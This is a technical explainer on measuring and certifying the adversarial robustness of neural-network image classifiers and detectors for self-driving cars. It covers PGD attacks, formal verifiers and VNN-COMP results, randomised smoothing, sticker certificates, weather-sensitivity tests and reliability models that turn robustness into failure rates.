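Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers, and let f(x) be the label that the network gives it. Let S(x) be the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of x that the claim covers. The network is pointwise robust at x if

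f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

S(x) usually contains all images within some distance ε of x. Two distances are common:

- the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single number, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|;
- the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

L-infinity and L2 distance can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which here run from 0 to 1. Changing one number by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 on both measures. Changing every number by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of only 0.01 but an L2 distance of 3.9. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without the type of distance and the value of ε.

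Testers measure adversarial robustness with three scores. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which an attack program finds no perturbation in the allowed set that makes the label wrong. The smallest successful perturbation is the smallest distance from the original image at which an attack finds a wrong label, usually averaged over many images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation in the set changes the label. Both accuracy scores require the original label to be correct, while pointwise robustness requires only that the label not change.

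Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack fools it on 250 of those 900, and a proof shows that no permitted change to the image could fool it on another 400. Accuracy under attack is then 65 percent, and certified accuracy is 40 percent. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, because neither the attack nor the proof succeeded on the remaining 250 correctly labeled images. A stronger attack could lower the upper figure, and a better proof method could raise the lower one.

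### Why attack scores come out too high

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient, which measures how the score for the correct label responds to a tiny change in each pixel value. It then moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and moves the image back into the perturbation set if it has left. It repeats this many times, then starts again from other random points in case it got stuck.

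Many early defences blocked gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, though, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, or by trial and error using only the network's outputs. Developers had often tested their own defences with a single weak attack, so their published scores fell sharply when other researchers used stronger ones.

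Researchers responded with standardised attack suites. The widely used AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. One of the four needs only the network's outputs. Standardisation makes scores comparable and stops developers from choosing an easy test. But the score is still only an upper limit on robustness, because a defence can defeat those four attacks and fail against others. Careful evaluators therefore also design an attack for the particular defence.

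*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes SoundnessBench, a test set whose designers planted adversarial examples in its networks that PGD has difficulty finding. Every problem in the set has one, so any claim of robustness on these problems is false, even if many attacks have failed.

Training a network on adversarial examples makes it more robust but usually less accurate on unaltered images. Kaulen and colleagues' competition includes two networks trained mostly in this way, for L-infinity changes of up to 1/255 and 2/255. They correctly label only 62 and 60 percent of unaltered images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their low accuracy is probably due in part to their small size, about 70,000 parameters each.

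### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs is enough to show how a proof works and why it can fail. The inputs are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and each may move by up to 0.1. The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The final score is h₁ + h₂ − 0.3, and the label stays the same as long as the score is above 0. For the unaltered inputs, the score is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.4.

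The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, one layer at a time:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Score | 0 | 0.8 |

The lower bound on the score is 0, and a proof requires it to be above 0, so the method can't prove that the network is robust, even though it is. The first unit reaches its lowest value only when x₂ is 0.5 and the second only when x₂ is 0.3, so no single input can produce both. The intervals don't record which inputs produced each value, so the bound allows for this impossible combination.

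In this range, neither ReLU ever receives a negative number, so the score is simply

(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.3 = 2x₁ − 0.8

The input x₂ cancels out, and the minimum is 0.2, at x₁ = 0.5. A better method, linear bound propagation, carries formulas like this through the network instead of intervals, so it can use such cancellations.

The same formula gives the true limit of this network's robustness. If both inputs equal 0.4, the score is 0, so a change of 0.2 is enough to lose the label. Intervals can prove robustness only for changes smaller than 0.1.

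A poor attack errs in the other direction. Suppose the attacker tries to shrink h₁ by lowering x₁ and raising x₂ in equal steps. After a change of 0.1, h₁ is zero, but h₂ hasn't changed, so the score stays at 0.2 however far the attacker goes. A tester relying on this attack would conclude that no perturbation succeeds.

### Splitting the problem into cases

The proof is harder if each input may move by 0.15. The quantity x₁ − x₂ can now be anything from −0.1 to 0.5, so the first ReLU may or may not set it to zero. Intervals give a lower bound of −0.1 for the score. A branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem at the uncertain ReLU and treats each case separately:

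- If x₁ is at least x₂, the score is 2x₁ − 0.8. Since x₁ is at least 0.45, the score is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, h₁ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.8. Both inputs are at least 0.45, so the score is again at least 0.1.

The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. The second case depends on the condition that x₁ is less than x₂. Without it, the verifier would take the lowest possible x₂, 0.25, and get −0.1, which is inconclusive. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds such conditions into its bounds. It also replaces each uncertain ReLU with straight-line bounds and searches for the slopes that give the tightest result. In this small example, a good choice of slope proves the property without splitting, but large networks often need splitting as well.

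An exact method can write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each uncertain ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Given enough time, the solver finds either a proof or a counterexample. But 50 uncertain units have about 10¹⁵ combinations of active and inactive, and a large network can have thousands. Solvers rule out most combinations without examining them but can still take far too long.

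### What the verifiers can handle

Developers of verification software compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third.

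The number of problems a verifier can solve depends heavily on the network. The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2025 results on four sets of problems. The time limits in the second and third rows are averages calculated from the 2026 budgets.

| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
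| Indoor objects, small camera movements (MetaRoom) | 5,376 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 210 s | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 s | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The table shows how much a verifier can decide, not how robust typical networks are, so these shares are not certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100, the team that set the problems removed images for which a simple method had already found a proof, and kept only some of those with known adversarial examples. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The MetaRoom problems involve the largest networks in the table, yet nearly all were solvable, largely because the allowed changes are tiny.

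The images are very small compared with those from a car's camera. A CIFAR-100 image has 32 by 32 pixels, while a modest camera image of 640 by 480 has 300 times as many. The 2026 competition also included a network with 138 million parameters that classifies 224 by 224 images, but there were only 18 problems for it, with a combined time limit of six hours. Some of these problems allow a change to just one pixel.

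One set concerns traffic signs. Its three networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters and take images 30 to 64 pixels wide. Each problem has a time limit of 480 seconds, so checking one second of driving at 10 images per second could take 80 minutes. Engineers can therefore use these proofs on selected test images but not in a moving car.

A verifier's answer can also be wrong. In 2025, the tool NNV received credit for proofs on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, while α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples on 29. These add up to 219, so at least 19 problems had both a "proof" and a counterexample. One possible cause is that NNV can use a method for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

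Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can also affect whether a counterexample is valid. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. When they rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong answers attributed to NNV rose from 0 to 19. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed inputs. They accepted small discrepancies in the output, but didn't penalise other tools over these borderline cases. It would be safer for verifiers to produce proofs that independent software can check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

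### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks because it does not analyse their internal structure. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and runs the network on many noisy copies of the image. The smoothed classifier outputs the most common label.

Let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the label A. If there are only two labels and pA is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps label A under every change with an L2 size below

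R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula comes from the worst possible case, in which the boundary between the labels is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. If the image is a distance R from such a boundary, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(R/σ). Setting this equal to pA gives the formula. No other boundary with the same pA allows a smaller change to succeed.

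With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The tester has to estimate pA from samples. By the failure-free rule, if about 300 noisy copies all receive label A, the tester can be 95 percent confident that pA is at least 0.99. The certificate then has the same confidence. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a car that relied on it would have to run the network many times for each camera image.

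A radius of 1.16 is tiny compared with a sticker. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a sticker of 50 by 50 pixels covers 7,500 numbers. If it changes each of them by 0.3, its L2 size is

√(7,500 × 0.3²) = √675 ≈ 26

or 22 times the certified radius. A sticker that makes changes of this size would fit within the certificate only if it covered no more than five pixels.

More sampling hardly helps. Raising pA to 0.9999 would take about 30,000 noisy copies, all given the same label, and would increase the radius only to 1.86. Stronger noise doesn't help either, because with pA at 0.99, a radius of 26 requires a σ of about 11, which would completely obscure an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

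### Certificates for stickers

Certifying robustness to stickers requires a different perturbation set, one that allows any change within a small area. One approach is to have the network classify parts of the image separately, then choose the label with the most votes. For example, it might classify vertical strips 20 pixels wide, one starting at each of the 224 columns and wrapping around at the edge. A sticker 50 pixels wide can overlap at most 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 strips. In the worst case, the attacker moves all 69 votes from the correct label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 138. If the correct label leads by more than 138 votes, no sticker of this size can change the result, whatever its pattern or position. With two labels, 182 of the 224 votes are enough.

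This covers the sticker that lay far outside the smoothing certificate. But each vote uses only 9 percent of the image, so the network may perform poorly even without an attacker. The designer also has to fix the number and size of the stickers in advance. Two 50-pixel stickers far apart could touch 138 strips and reduce the lead by 276, which is more than the total number of votes.

A distant stop sign might be only 30 pixels wide, so a 50-pixel sticker could hide it completely, and no method can recover information missing from the image. A useful certificate would have to limit the sticker's size relative to the sign, and the sign would have to span enough pixels at the distance where the car must start braking.

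### Changes of light and viewpoint

Small pixel distances also describe ordinary changes in a scene poorly. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) compares two altered versions of a handwritten digit. A brightened version, still easy to read, was at an L-infinity distance of 17.16 from the original. A version with random noise, whose correct label was less clear, was at 16.02. Any perturbation set large enough to include the brightened digit therefore also includes images that the network can't reasonably be expected to classify.

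Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead define the perturbation set by the transformation itself. For light, each pixel value p becomes μp + ν, where μ changes the contrast and ν the brightness. The network is robust for an image if it assigns the same label for every allowed pair of μ and ν. They also cover shifts and changes of scale. They add the transformation to the front of the network as extra layers, then encode the combined network as a mixed-integer linear program. The method is exact, so with enough computing time it either finds a misclassification or proves that none exists. However, it checks only one image at a time, and they demonstrated it on a network that reads handwritten digits.

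A change of viewpoint is harder because the camera may see surfaces that were hidden in the original image. MetaRoom uses a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate what the camera would see from nearby positions. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel over a movement, and a verifier must then prove that the label stays the same for every combination of values in those ranges. Those combinations include many images that no camera movement could produce, the kind of excess that Kouvaros and Lomuscio wanted to avoid.

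The MetaRoom results include proofs for 94 of 100 problems, but these cover only camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in under a microsecond. The proofs show that the method works but have no direct use for a camera on a moving vehicle.

Another approach uses a neural network to generate the images. In one set of problems in the competition, this generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and four other numbers control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must either prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance while all five numbers vary within small ranges, or find a counterexample. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 21 problems, with 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

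This property is close to what a car needs because it limits the error in distance rather than keeping a label unchanged. It resembles the perception contracts described earlier. Five inputs are also far easier to search than thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include fog or motorcycles.

### Certificates for object detectors

Most of these certificates are for classifiers, which give the whole image one label. A car's detector outputs many boxes, so engineers must first decide which changes in the output matter. In the competition's detector problems, the property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object with a score above a set threshold. This is a guarantee against hiding attacks but not appearing attacks.

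The detector is a version of YOLOv2, but its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one to make verification feasible. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, which have less than 1 percent as many pixels as a 640 by 480 image. The 2026 set has 72 problems with an average time limit of 300 seconds. Proofs for detectors as large as those in cars therefore seem some way off, at least with exact methods.

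### Fog, low sun and a parked ambulance

Engineers can also measure a detector's sensitivity to ordinary conditions, without assuming an attack. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph and recorded the scores of five publicly available detectors at each distance. Scores below 0.20 counted as zero. The average of the five scores had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay at or above that level.

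At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. Vassilev and colleagues used 25.55 metres in all the simulations.

The first set of tests had 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, from a clear view to a heavily obscured sign. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more obstacles, such as trees and poles. It also included some deliberately altered signs, so this part of the study involved some attacks.

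Fog and a low sun reduced the scores most. Obstructions delayed detection, and all of these effects were worse at longer distances. The table shows some of the failures that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail:

| Conditions | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance at which the score finally passed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | 12.55 m |
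| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Low sun, heavy rain and fog, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Low sun, thick fog, altered sign | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

A car travelling at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction. In all six scenarios, it would therefore reach the sign before it began to brake, or just after. Some scores also fell as the car approached. On the rainy night, the average rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then dropped to 0.55 three metres later.

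The test is stricter than it looks because it averages the detectors' scores. If four detectors each give 0.9 and a fifth finds nothing, the average is 0.72, which counts as a failure. But the test is more lenient than it looks in heavy rain, because it still assumes the stopping distance for a dry road. A car on a wet road would need to detect the sign about 25 metres earlier, so a scenario that passed in the rain might still be dangerous.

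Vassilev and colleagues report that the detectors performed well in a significant portion of the scenarios, but they don't give an overall failure rate. Even if they did, it would weight rare and common weather equally. They also note that the simulator's images are not photorealistic and lack the motion blur of a real camera. The results are most useful for finding conditions that a manufacturer should investigate or exclude from the operational design domain.

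They checked the findings on two drives in a real car with a human driver, while a person stood partly in front of a stop sign. At 10 mph, the average score was above 0.75 for most of the approach, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at roughly 10 metres, and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, it was close to zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres.

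Vassilev and colleagues also used the spread of the five scores as a rough measure of uncertainty, reasoning that detectors tend to disagree about difficult images. The spread was wide in many of the simulated failures. But in the drive at 25 mph, it was very narrow when the car reached its stopping distance, because all five detectors had failed to find the sign.

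## Does a robustness figure say how often the component will fail?

A robustness figure describes how a network responds to changes around particular images, whereas a failure rate describes how often it errs on the images it processes in use. After reviewing the methods then available for proving pointwise robustness, Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan wrote that they "fail to see the claim" about an autonomous system's safety that such robustness could support. Their technical note is part of *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), from the British and Japanese research project TIGARS.

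Their argument has four main premises:

- nobody can list the images a car will meet, so proofs about chosen images don't cover the rest;
- the size of the neighbourhood around each image is arbitrary;
- distance in pixel values is a poor measure of what people see;
- the property only matters against an attacker who has to alter a given image undetectably, while a real attacker can simply cover the stop sign.

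They added that nobody had shown how to use such proofs in a real-time system, which still seems true given how long the verifiers described earlier take to run.

### How the premises have held up

The first premise is correct, but an assessor doesn't need a list of future images if she can sample from them. If she draws 3,000 images at random from the operational profile and proves that the network is robust at every one, the failure-free rule lets her be 95 percent confident that it is robust at no fewer than 999 in 1,000 future images. This still isn't an error rate, because the network can be robust at an image it labels wrongly. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts robustness as evidence of reliability only when the label is correct.

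In the standard image collections that researchers have checked, any two images with different correct labels are at least a distance 2r apart, where r is usually three to seven times the radius used in robustness studies. A neighbourhood with a radius smaller than r should therefore have a single correct label, which gives engineers a partial basis for choosing its size.

But r comes from a finite collection of images, and adding more images can only make it smaller. Foggy images can make it much smaller. Suppose two street images, one with a pedestrian and one without, differ by at most 0.5 in any pixel value. In fog that replaces 90 percent of every pixel value with the same grey, the difference shrinks to 0.05, so r can be at most 0.025. A neighbourhood small enough for clear images could then include foggy images both with and without a pedestrian.

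The third premise, about human perception, has held up best. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, measured robustness to haze, contrast changes and blur instead of small pixel changes. Their model of haze replaces each pixel value x with

(1 − h)x + hC

where C is the colour of the haze and h is its density, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for a solid block of colour. For each image, a search finds the density at which the network's label becomes wrong. They tried this on six networks that read seven German speed limit signs from images of 32 by 32 pixels.

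Paterson and colleagues also used a verifier to find the smallest L-infinity change that altered the label for two of the smaller networks, 1A and 1B. On one image, a change of 0.002 was enough to change 1A's label, while 1B withstood changes up to 0.006. By this measure, 1B was three times as robust, yet it failed at a haze density of 0.53, while 1A did not fail until 0.62. The published table covers six images. The two measures rank the networks in opposite orders on two of them, and on the other four the L-infinity figures are tied but the haze figures differ. Paterson and colleagues selected these examples, so they show that the measures can disagree but not how often.

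Good robustness to haze can also be an accident. The two most accurate networks both labelled a solid block of colour as the same speed limit sign, so signs with that limit seemed almost immune to haze. A haze limit is also not a failure rate. To convert one into the other, an engineer would have to know how often each density of haze occurs on the road, and h only roughly represents the density of real haze.

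The strength of the fourth premise as an objection depends on the perturbation set. It is strong against certificates that cover tiny changes to every pixel, because the attacks that worked outdoors used visible stickers and posters. It is weaker against certificates for stickers, which cover any change within a limited area. No certificate covers an attacker who removes the sign, but a vision component couldn't read a missing sign anyway.

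### Adding up the cells

The most direct reply to Khlaaf and Ryan is the Reliability Assessment Model, which Zhao and colleagues introduced and Dong and colleagues extended to images. It uses robustness tests to estimate the probability of misclassification per input. Engineers divide all possible inputs into small cells, estimate the share of inputs wᵢ that fall in each cell and the network's error rate eᵢ there, and add up the products:

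probability of misclassification = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Here is an invented example in which the cells form three groups:

| Group of cells | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Rain or dusk | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000099 |
| Thick fog and low sun | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.000200 |
| All inputs | 1 | | 0.000308 |

The total is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, and 65 percent of it comes from conditions that make up one image in a thousand. Eliminating every error in clear daylight would reduce the total by only 3 percent, while halving the error rate in fog would reduce it by about a third.

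The result also depends on knowing how common the fog is. If engineers collect 10,000 images and find that 10 belong to the foggy group, that group's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0018. The total would then lie between about 2.0 and 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, even if every error rate in the table were exactly right.

The figure of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ is a probability per image. At 10 images a second, it means about 11 errors an hour, most of them probably harmless. Engineers can't convert it directly into a rate of missed pedestrians, because the definition treats successive inputs as independent, while real misses tend to cluster.

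The cells in the actual method are much smaller than these groups. Each is a neighbourhood with a radius below r, so all the inputs in it share one correct label. The engineers use existing data to estimate what share of inputs falls in each cell, with a standard technique that spreads each data point's weight over its surroundings. To estimate a cell's error rate, they generate random inputs inside it and count how many the network labels wrongly. They calculate a variance for each estimate and combine the variances into an upper confidence limit for the total.

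### What the model assumes

Dong and colleagues state their assumptions openly:

- Inputs with different correct labels are a minimum distance apart, and existing data give a good estimate of that distance.
- All inputs in a cell smaller than this distance have the same correct label.
- The data are a random sample from the operational profile.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
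- Inputs occur evenly throughout each cell.
- The estimates of shares and error rates are independent of each other.
- When engineers can examine only some of the cells, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty.

The third assumption often fails because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples of each class, regardless of how common each class is on the road. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting for this by reweighting the data, which needs no extra labelling.

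The fourth assumption is more troubling. Most cells contain no labelled data, so the engineers run the network on random inputs from each cell and treat its most common answer as correct. Suppose one such cell contains images of a pedestrian with a large umbrella, and the network fails to detect her in 95 percent of them. The method then treats "no pedestrian" as the correct answer and records an error rate of 5 percent instead of 95. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions, and propose paying people to label such cells, but somebody has to find those cells first.

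### What the experiments found

The simplest experiments used points in a square instead of images. For a challenge set by the engineering company Siemens, Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49 percent, while the network's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8 percent. On a second, sparser set of points, the estimate was 0.83 percent and the test error was 8 percent.

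They attribute these gaps to the networks' robustness, because testing many points around each known one gave few errors. However, if the test points are a random sample from the operational profile, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same probability. A tenfold gap therefore suggests that the model underestimates that probability, unless the test set was very small. The voting rule is a likely cause, because it counts a cell as correct even when the cell lies entirely on the wrong side of the network's boundary.

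The published confidence limits also need checking. For the Siemens data, the upper limit is 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. Applying the method's formula to the variance in the same table gives an upper limit of 0.88 percent, so either the variance or the published limit is probably wrong.

Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training in experiments on images. Adversarial training reduced the estimated probability of misclassification on handwritten digits, small photographs and images from a simulated underwater vehicle. But on a small wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, it reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they concluded that such a large loss of accuracy could make the detector less reliable overall. This is probably their most useful result for a car maker, because it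 suggests that making a network more robust can make it fail more often.

### Too many cells

Dividing the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small CIFAR-10 photograph into only five parts would produce about 10 to the power of 2,147 cells, far too many to examine. Dong and colleagues therefore changed the method for images. A second neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the engineers estimate the operational profile from these lists. They then turn a random selection of the lists back into images, test the original network on small random variations of each image, and average the error rates, weighted by the estimated profile.

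For the underwater vehicle, the compression reduced 196,608 numbers to 8. The reconstructed images kept the main features of the objects but blurred the background. This blurring may be acceptable for images of a gas canister in a tank, but in a street scene the background could include a pedestrian.

The change also means that the method examines only the neighbourhoods of images somebody has already collected. Each neighbourhood takes 6.74 seconds on CIFAR-10, so 10,000 would take a manageable 19 hours or so. Dong and colleagues say that learning the operational profile from sparse data is an unsolved problem, but they expect it to be easier for self-driving cars because companies have recorded so many miles of driving.

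### Random changes and chosen ones

The idea of measuring robustness as a probability comes partly from *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018). The paper estimates the proportion of altered inputs that violate a property, such as keeping the same label, when the alterations follow a stated distribution. This proportion shows how common counterexamples are, whereas a conventional verifier reports only that one exists.

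Plain sampling would take hundreds of millions of attempts to estimate a proportion of 10⁻⁸. Webb and colleagues adapted a faster method called multi-level splitting. It starts with random alterations and keeps the 10% that come closest to changing the label. It generates new alterations near those, keeps the closest 10% again, and continues until the label changes. If this takes eight rounds, the proportion is about 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 alterations per round, the estimate needs thousands of attempts.

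Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply a similar idea to the whole range of inputs. They require the network to be robust with at least a stated probability when inputs follow a non-adversarial distribution. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists 15 papers on such estimates, nearly all about image classification, and notes that the field had no common benchmark. *PRBench* (2025) has since proposed one. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution of the changes is unknown, as it usually is on a road.

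A network can do extremely well on these measures and still be easy to attack. For example, a toy classifier for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels might multiply each of an image's 150,528 numbers by either 1 or −1, add the results and choose the label by whether the total is above zero. If every number changes at random by up to 0.01, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by about 2. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move the total by 1,505.

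An image whose total is 22 looks almost perfectly robust to random changes, which would alter its label with a probability below 10⁻²². The attacker can still alter the label by changing each number by only 0.00015. Zhao therefore treats probabilistic robustness as evidence about safety in ordinary use and worst-case robustness as evidence about security.

### Estimates for each driving situation

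CUBICS, the method that Herd and colleagues use to estimate performance by driving situation, doesn't alter any images. With a recent detector, YOLOv12, and a public collection of American driving images, it gave these results for people:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
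| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

Each estimate starts by assuming one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 5 out of 22 gives 25 percent instead of 23. With so few people, the 95 percent interval for fog runs from about 10 to 44 percent. The detector is almost certainly worse in fog at dawn or dusk than in clear daylight, but an engineer would need more images to know how much worse. When Herd and colleagues varied the starting assumption from pessimistic to optimistic, the estimate for fog moved from 21.7 to 28.3 percent, while the estimate for clear daylight hardly changed.

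Combining the results from each situation gave the same overall detection rate as pooling all the images, but with about 21 times as much stated uncertainty. The pooled figure looks more precise than it should because thousands of clear images outweigh the few foggy ones.

The counts treat every miss as equally serious, whether the person is nearby in plain view or far away and half hidden. The count for a whole situation can also hide a weakness in part of it, such as poor detection of people in dark clothing at night. Narrower situations would reveal more of these weaknesses, but each would contain fewer images.

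The methods differ mainly in what an engineer would have to add to get a failure rate:

| Method | What changes | Result | Still needed for a failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise robustness | Any change within a set distance of one image | Whether any change alters the label | Correct labels and the frequency of such changes |
| Probabilistic robustness | Random changes to one image | Share of changes that alter the label | Correct labels and a random sample of images |
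| DeepCert | Haze, contrast or blur | Level at which the label becomes wrong | Frequency of each level |
| Reliability Assessment Model | Random changes to a weighted sample of images | Probability of error per image | Data that match the road |
| CUBICS | Driving situation | Detection rate for each situation and overall | Enough data from rare situations |

For a car in ordinary traffic, CUBICS seems the more trustworthy of the two, because it counts failures to detect real people whom human annotators had labelled. The Reliability Assessment Model tests more inputs, but most are artificial variations of existing images.

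### When somebody chooses the input

All these failure estimates weight inputs by how often they occur, and an attacker can change that frequency. A particular pattern of stickers has almost no chance of appearing on a stop sign by accident, but once somebody has made it, its frequency depends on how many copies people put up and where. Herd and colleagues accept that their method does not cover adversarial conditions nobody anticipated.

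In the worked example, attacked images would form a fourth group, making up an unknown share of inputs. Suppose the network has the 65 percent accuracy under attack and 40 percent certified accuracy from the earlier illustration. Its error rate on attacked images is then between 35 and 60 percent.

A cautious assessor could assume that every image is under attack. If the test images are representative, the probability of error is then at most about 60 percent. The assessor doesn't need to know how many attackers there are to use this bound, but it is nearly 2,000 times the ordinary error probability of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, and no regulator would accept a car with that bound. To get a useful one, engineers would need proofs for almost every image. The bound also covers only changes in the perturbation set, so it could be wrong for an attacker who uses a larger sticker.

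Alternatively, the assessor could assume an attack rate. If a is the share of images under attack, and 35 percent of those cause an error, the probability of error is

(1 − a) × 0.000308 + a × 0.35

Attacks add about 0.1 percent to the total if one image in a million is attacked, but more than double it if one in a thousand is. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on a, and none of the research described here gives a value for it. Past attack rates are a poor guide because attackers respond to events. The rate could be close to zero for years and then jump when somebody publishes a pattern that works on a popular car.

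An average also doesn't show how concentrated the harm would be. Suppose a poster at one busy crossing affects 5,000 encounters between pedestrians and driverless cars every day for three weeks. If the fleet has a billion encounters a year, the poster affects about 1 in 10,000 of them. This would barely change the annual figure, even though everyone who used the crossing during those three weeks would have been in danger.

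The calculation is more useful in reverse. If the tolerable probability of error is 4 × 10⁻⁴, the component meets it as long as fewer than about 1 image in 3,800 is under attack. The assessor can state this limit without claiming to know the attack rate, and the operator can look for signs that attacks are approaching it. This only works if the operator can recognise an attack. The 35 percent figure could also be too low if attackers have better methods than the testers did.

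The remaining option is to keep attacks out of the failure rate and make a separate claim about security. The failure rate then applies only when nobody is attacking the car. The security claim specifies which attacks the car resists, what an attacker would need to know, and how quickly the operator would notice and respond. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend analysing hazards with security in mind during development, then reviewing the analysis periodically and whenever a safety-related component changes or new threat information appears.

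A robustness certificate can also support a security claim. For example, a manufacturer might claim that no sticker covering less than a tenth of a stop sign can make the component miss the sign within 30 metres. A certificate for stickers of that size, on a representative sample of signs, would be direct evidence for this claim. Most published robustness figures are for invisible pixel changes and would not support it, so Khlaaf and Ryan's objection still applies to them.

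| Response to attacks | What it requires | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Assume every image is under attack | Proofs for a representative sample of images | An upper limit on errors, whatever the attack rate, for changes in the perturbation set |
| Assume an attack rate | A defensible rate and an error rate under attack | A single failure probability, or the highest attack rate the component can tolerate |
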